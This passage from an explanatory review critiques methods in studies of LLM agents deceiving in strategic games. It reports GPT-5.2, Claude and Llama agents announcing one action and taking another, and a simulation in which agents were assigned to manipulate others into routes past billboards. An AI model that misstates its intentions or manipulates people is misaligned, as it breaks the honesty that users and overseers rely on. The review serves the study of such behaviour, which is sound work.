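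Saad and colleagues scripted the deception in these games. They gave each evil player a tactic, such as cherry-picking, and one of three skill levels named after the Mach-IV questionnaire. Language models then wrote dialogue to fit. The small model's advantage may therefore come partly from learning the script's style. But all the trained versions also did better than the untrained one on 20 games between people, so they had learned something more general too. The comparison doesn't measure how often the newer models would choose to deceive.

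### Does the written plan cause the action?

A model's private plan may not show its intent, even when the plan matches a later action, because the plan is text that the model generates and may not reflect the computation behind its choice. Shi and colleagues therefore call their measure "self-reported".

The procedure makes the link harder to interpret. The prompts for the announcement and the action both include the agent's plan, labelled as its own. An agent might follow the plan just because it appears in the prompt. Asking for a plan could also encourage deception. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poje and colleagues in which private deliberation made language models more deceptive.

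Agents don't always follow their plans. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents planned and announced one action and then took another in 28% of all rounds. The near-perfect match between plans and actions in the diner's dilemma is therefore informative, and an agent's plan in that game could be useful for forecasting its action, whether or not the plan causes the action.

Researchers could test whether an agent's plan causes its action by replacing the plan with a different one before the agent acts and checking whether the action changes. In the poker study, Lin and Hou compared how agents played before and after they first described an opponent. The agents' play changed about twice as much as the play of agents without notes did at arbitrary points in the session, but the difference was not significant in one of the statistical tests (p = 0.26).

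### Games the models may have read about

Most of these games appear in textbooks, so a model could repeat a familiar answer without working out what anyone will do. Shi and colleagues used six well-known games, and the rules for one of them mention the El Farol bar. Recalling a textbook answer could explain why GPT-5.2 always ordered the expensive dish. It is a less likely explanation for why Llama announced "expensive" and then ordered the cheap dish, because that is not a textbook strategy.

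Liu and colleagues argue that training data did not leak into their results because a classic game is a whole class of games with different payoffs. This is unconvincing for the prisoner's dilemma, where the standard answer is the same for all payoffs. Randomly generating 11 of their 15 games was a better safeguard. Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour some of the usual words. In the poker study, even the agents without strategy advice had presumably been trained on text about poker.

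In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (May 2025), Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis tested Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the well-known version with many players, the best number depends on what the others will pick. With two players, the lower number always wins. If they pick 20 and 40, for instance, the average is 30 and the target is 20. The best choice is therefore 0, which a model would miss if it repeated the usual advice about guessing one step ahead of the crowd. The researchers also disguised the game and changed its settings to see whether the models' reasoning carried over.

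Many people miss the answer, 0, too. In the human data that Trencsenyi and colleagues used, 11.9% of students and 37.7% of experts chose it.

### Did the prompts ask for deception?

Shi and colleagues never told their agents to lie. They told them to maximise their own outcome, asked separately what they would do and what they would say, and reminded them that the final choice was private. These instructions at least suggest that an agent's announcement and its choice could differ. The trust scale also used its lowest rating for someone who "will definitely defect/lie". But the agents saw that scale only after the first round, and by then 90% of GPT-5.2 agents and all the Claude agents in the diner's dilemma had acted against their announcements.

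The prompts are therefore best understood as permitting deception and, in some games, rewarding it. The results are still informative, since someone who uses an agent to negotiate will also tell it to get the best outcome. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. They propose testing whether agents behave differently when they are penalized for breaking announcements, or when the instructions explain what an announcement means.

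Lin and Hou's poker agents were not told to deceive either, but bluffing is an accepted part of poker. Impostors in *Among Us* must avoid detection to win, so their role calls for concealment even if nobody tells them to lie.

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, explicitly assigned some agents to manipulate others. In their simulation of New York City, 100 "red" agents tried to persuade 150 "blue" agents to take routes that passed billboards. All the agents ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers retrained them over ten rounds. The blue agents refused more than 90% of suggestions to go straight to a billboard, yet in every round at least 70.7% of them ended up at one.

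These figures don't necessarily conflict, because an agent that gives in one time in ten has a 72% chance of giving in at least once over twelve encounters. But Sinha and colleagues counted every visit to a billboard, including any that an agent would have made without persuasion. To measure the effect of the red agents' persuasion, they would need to compare these results with those from a city that had the same billboards and no red agents.
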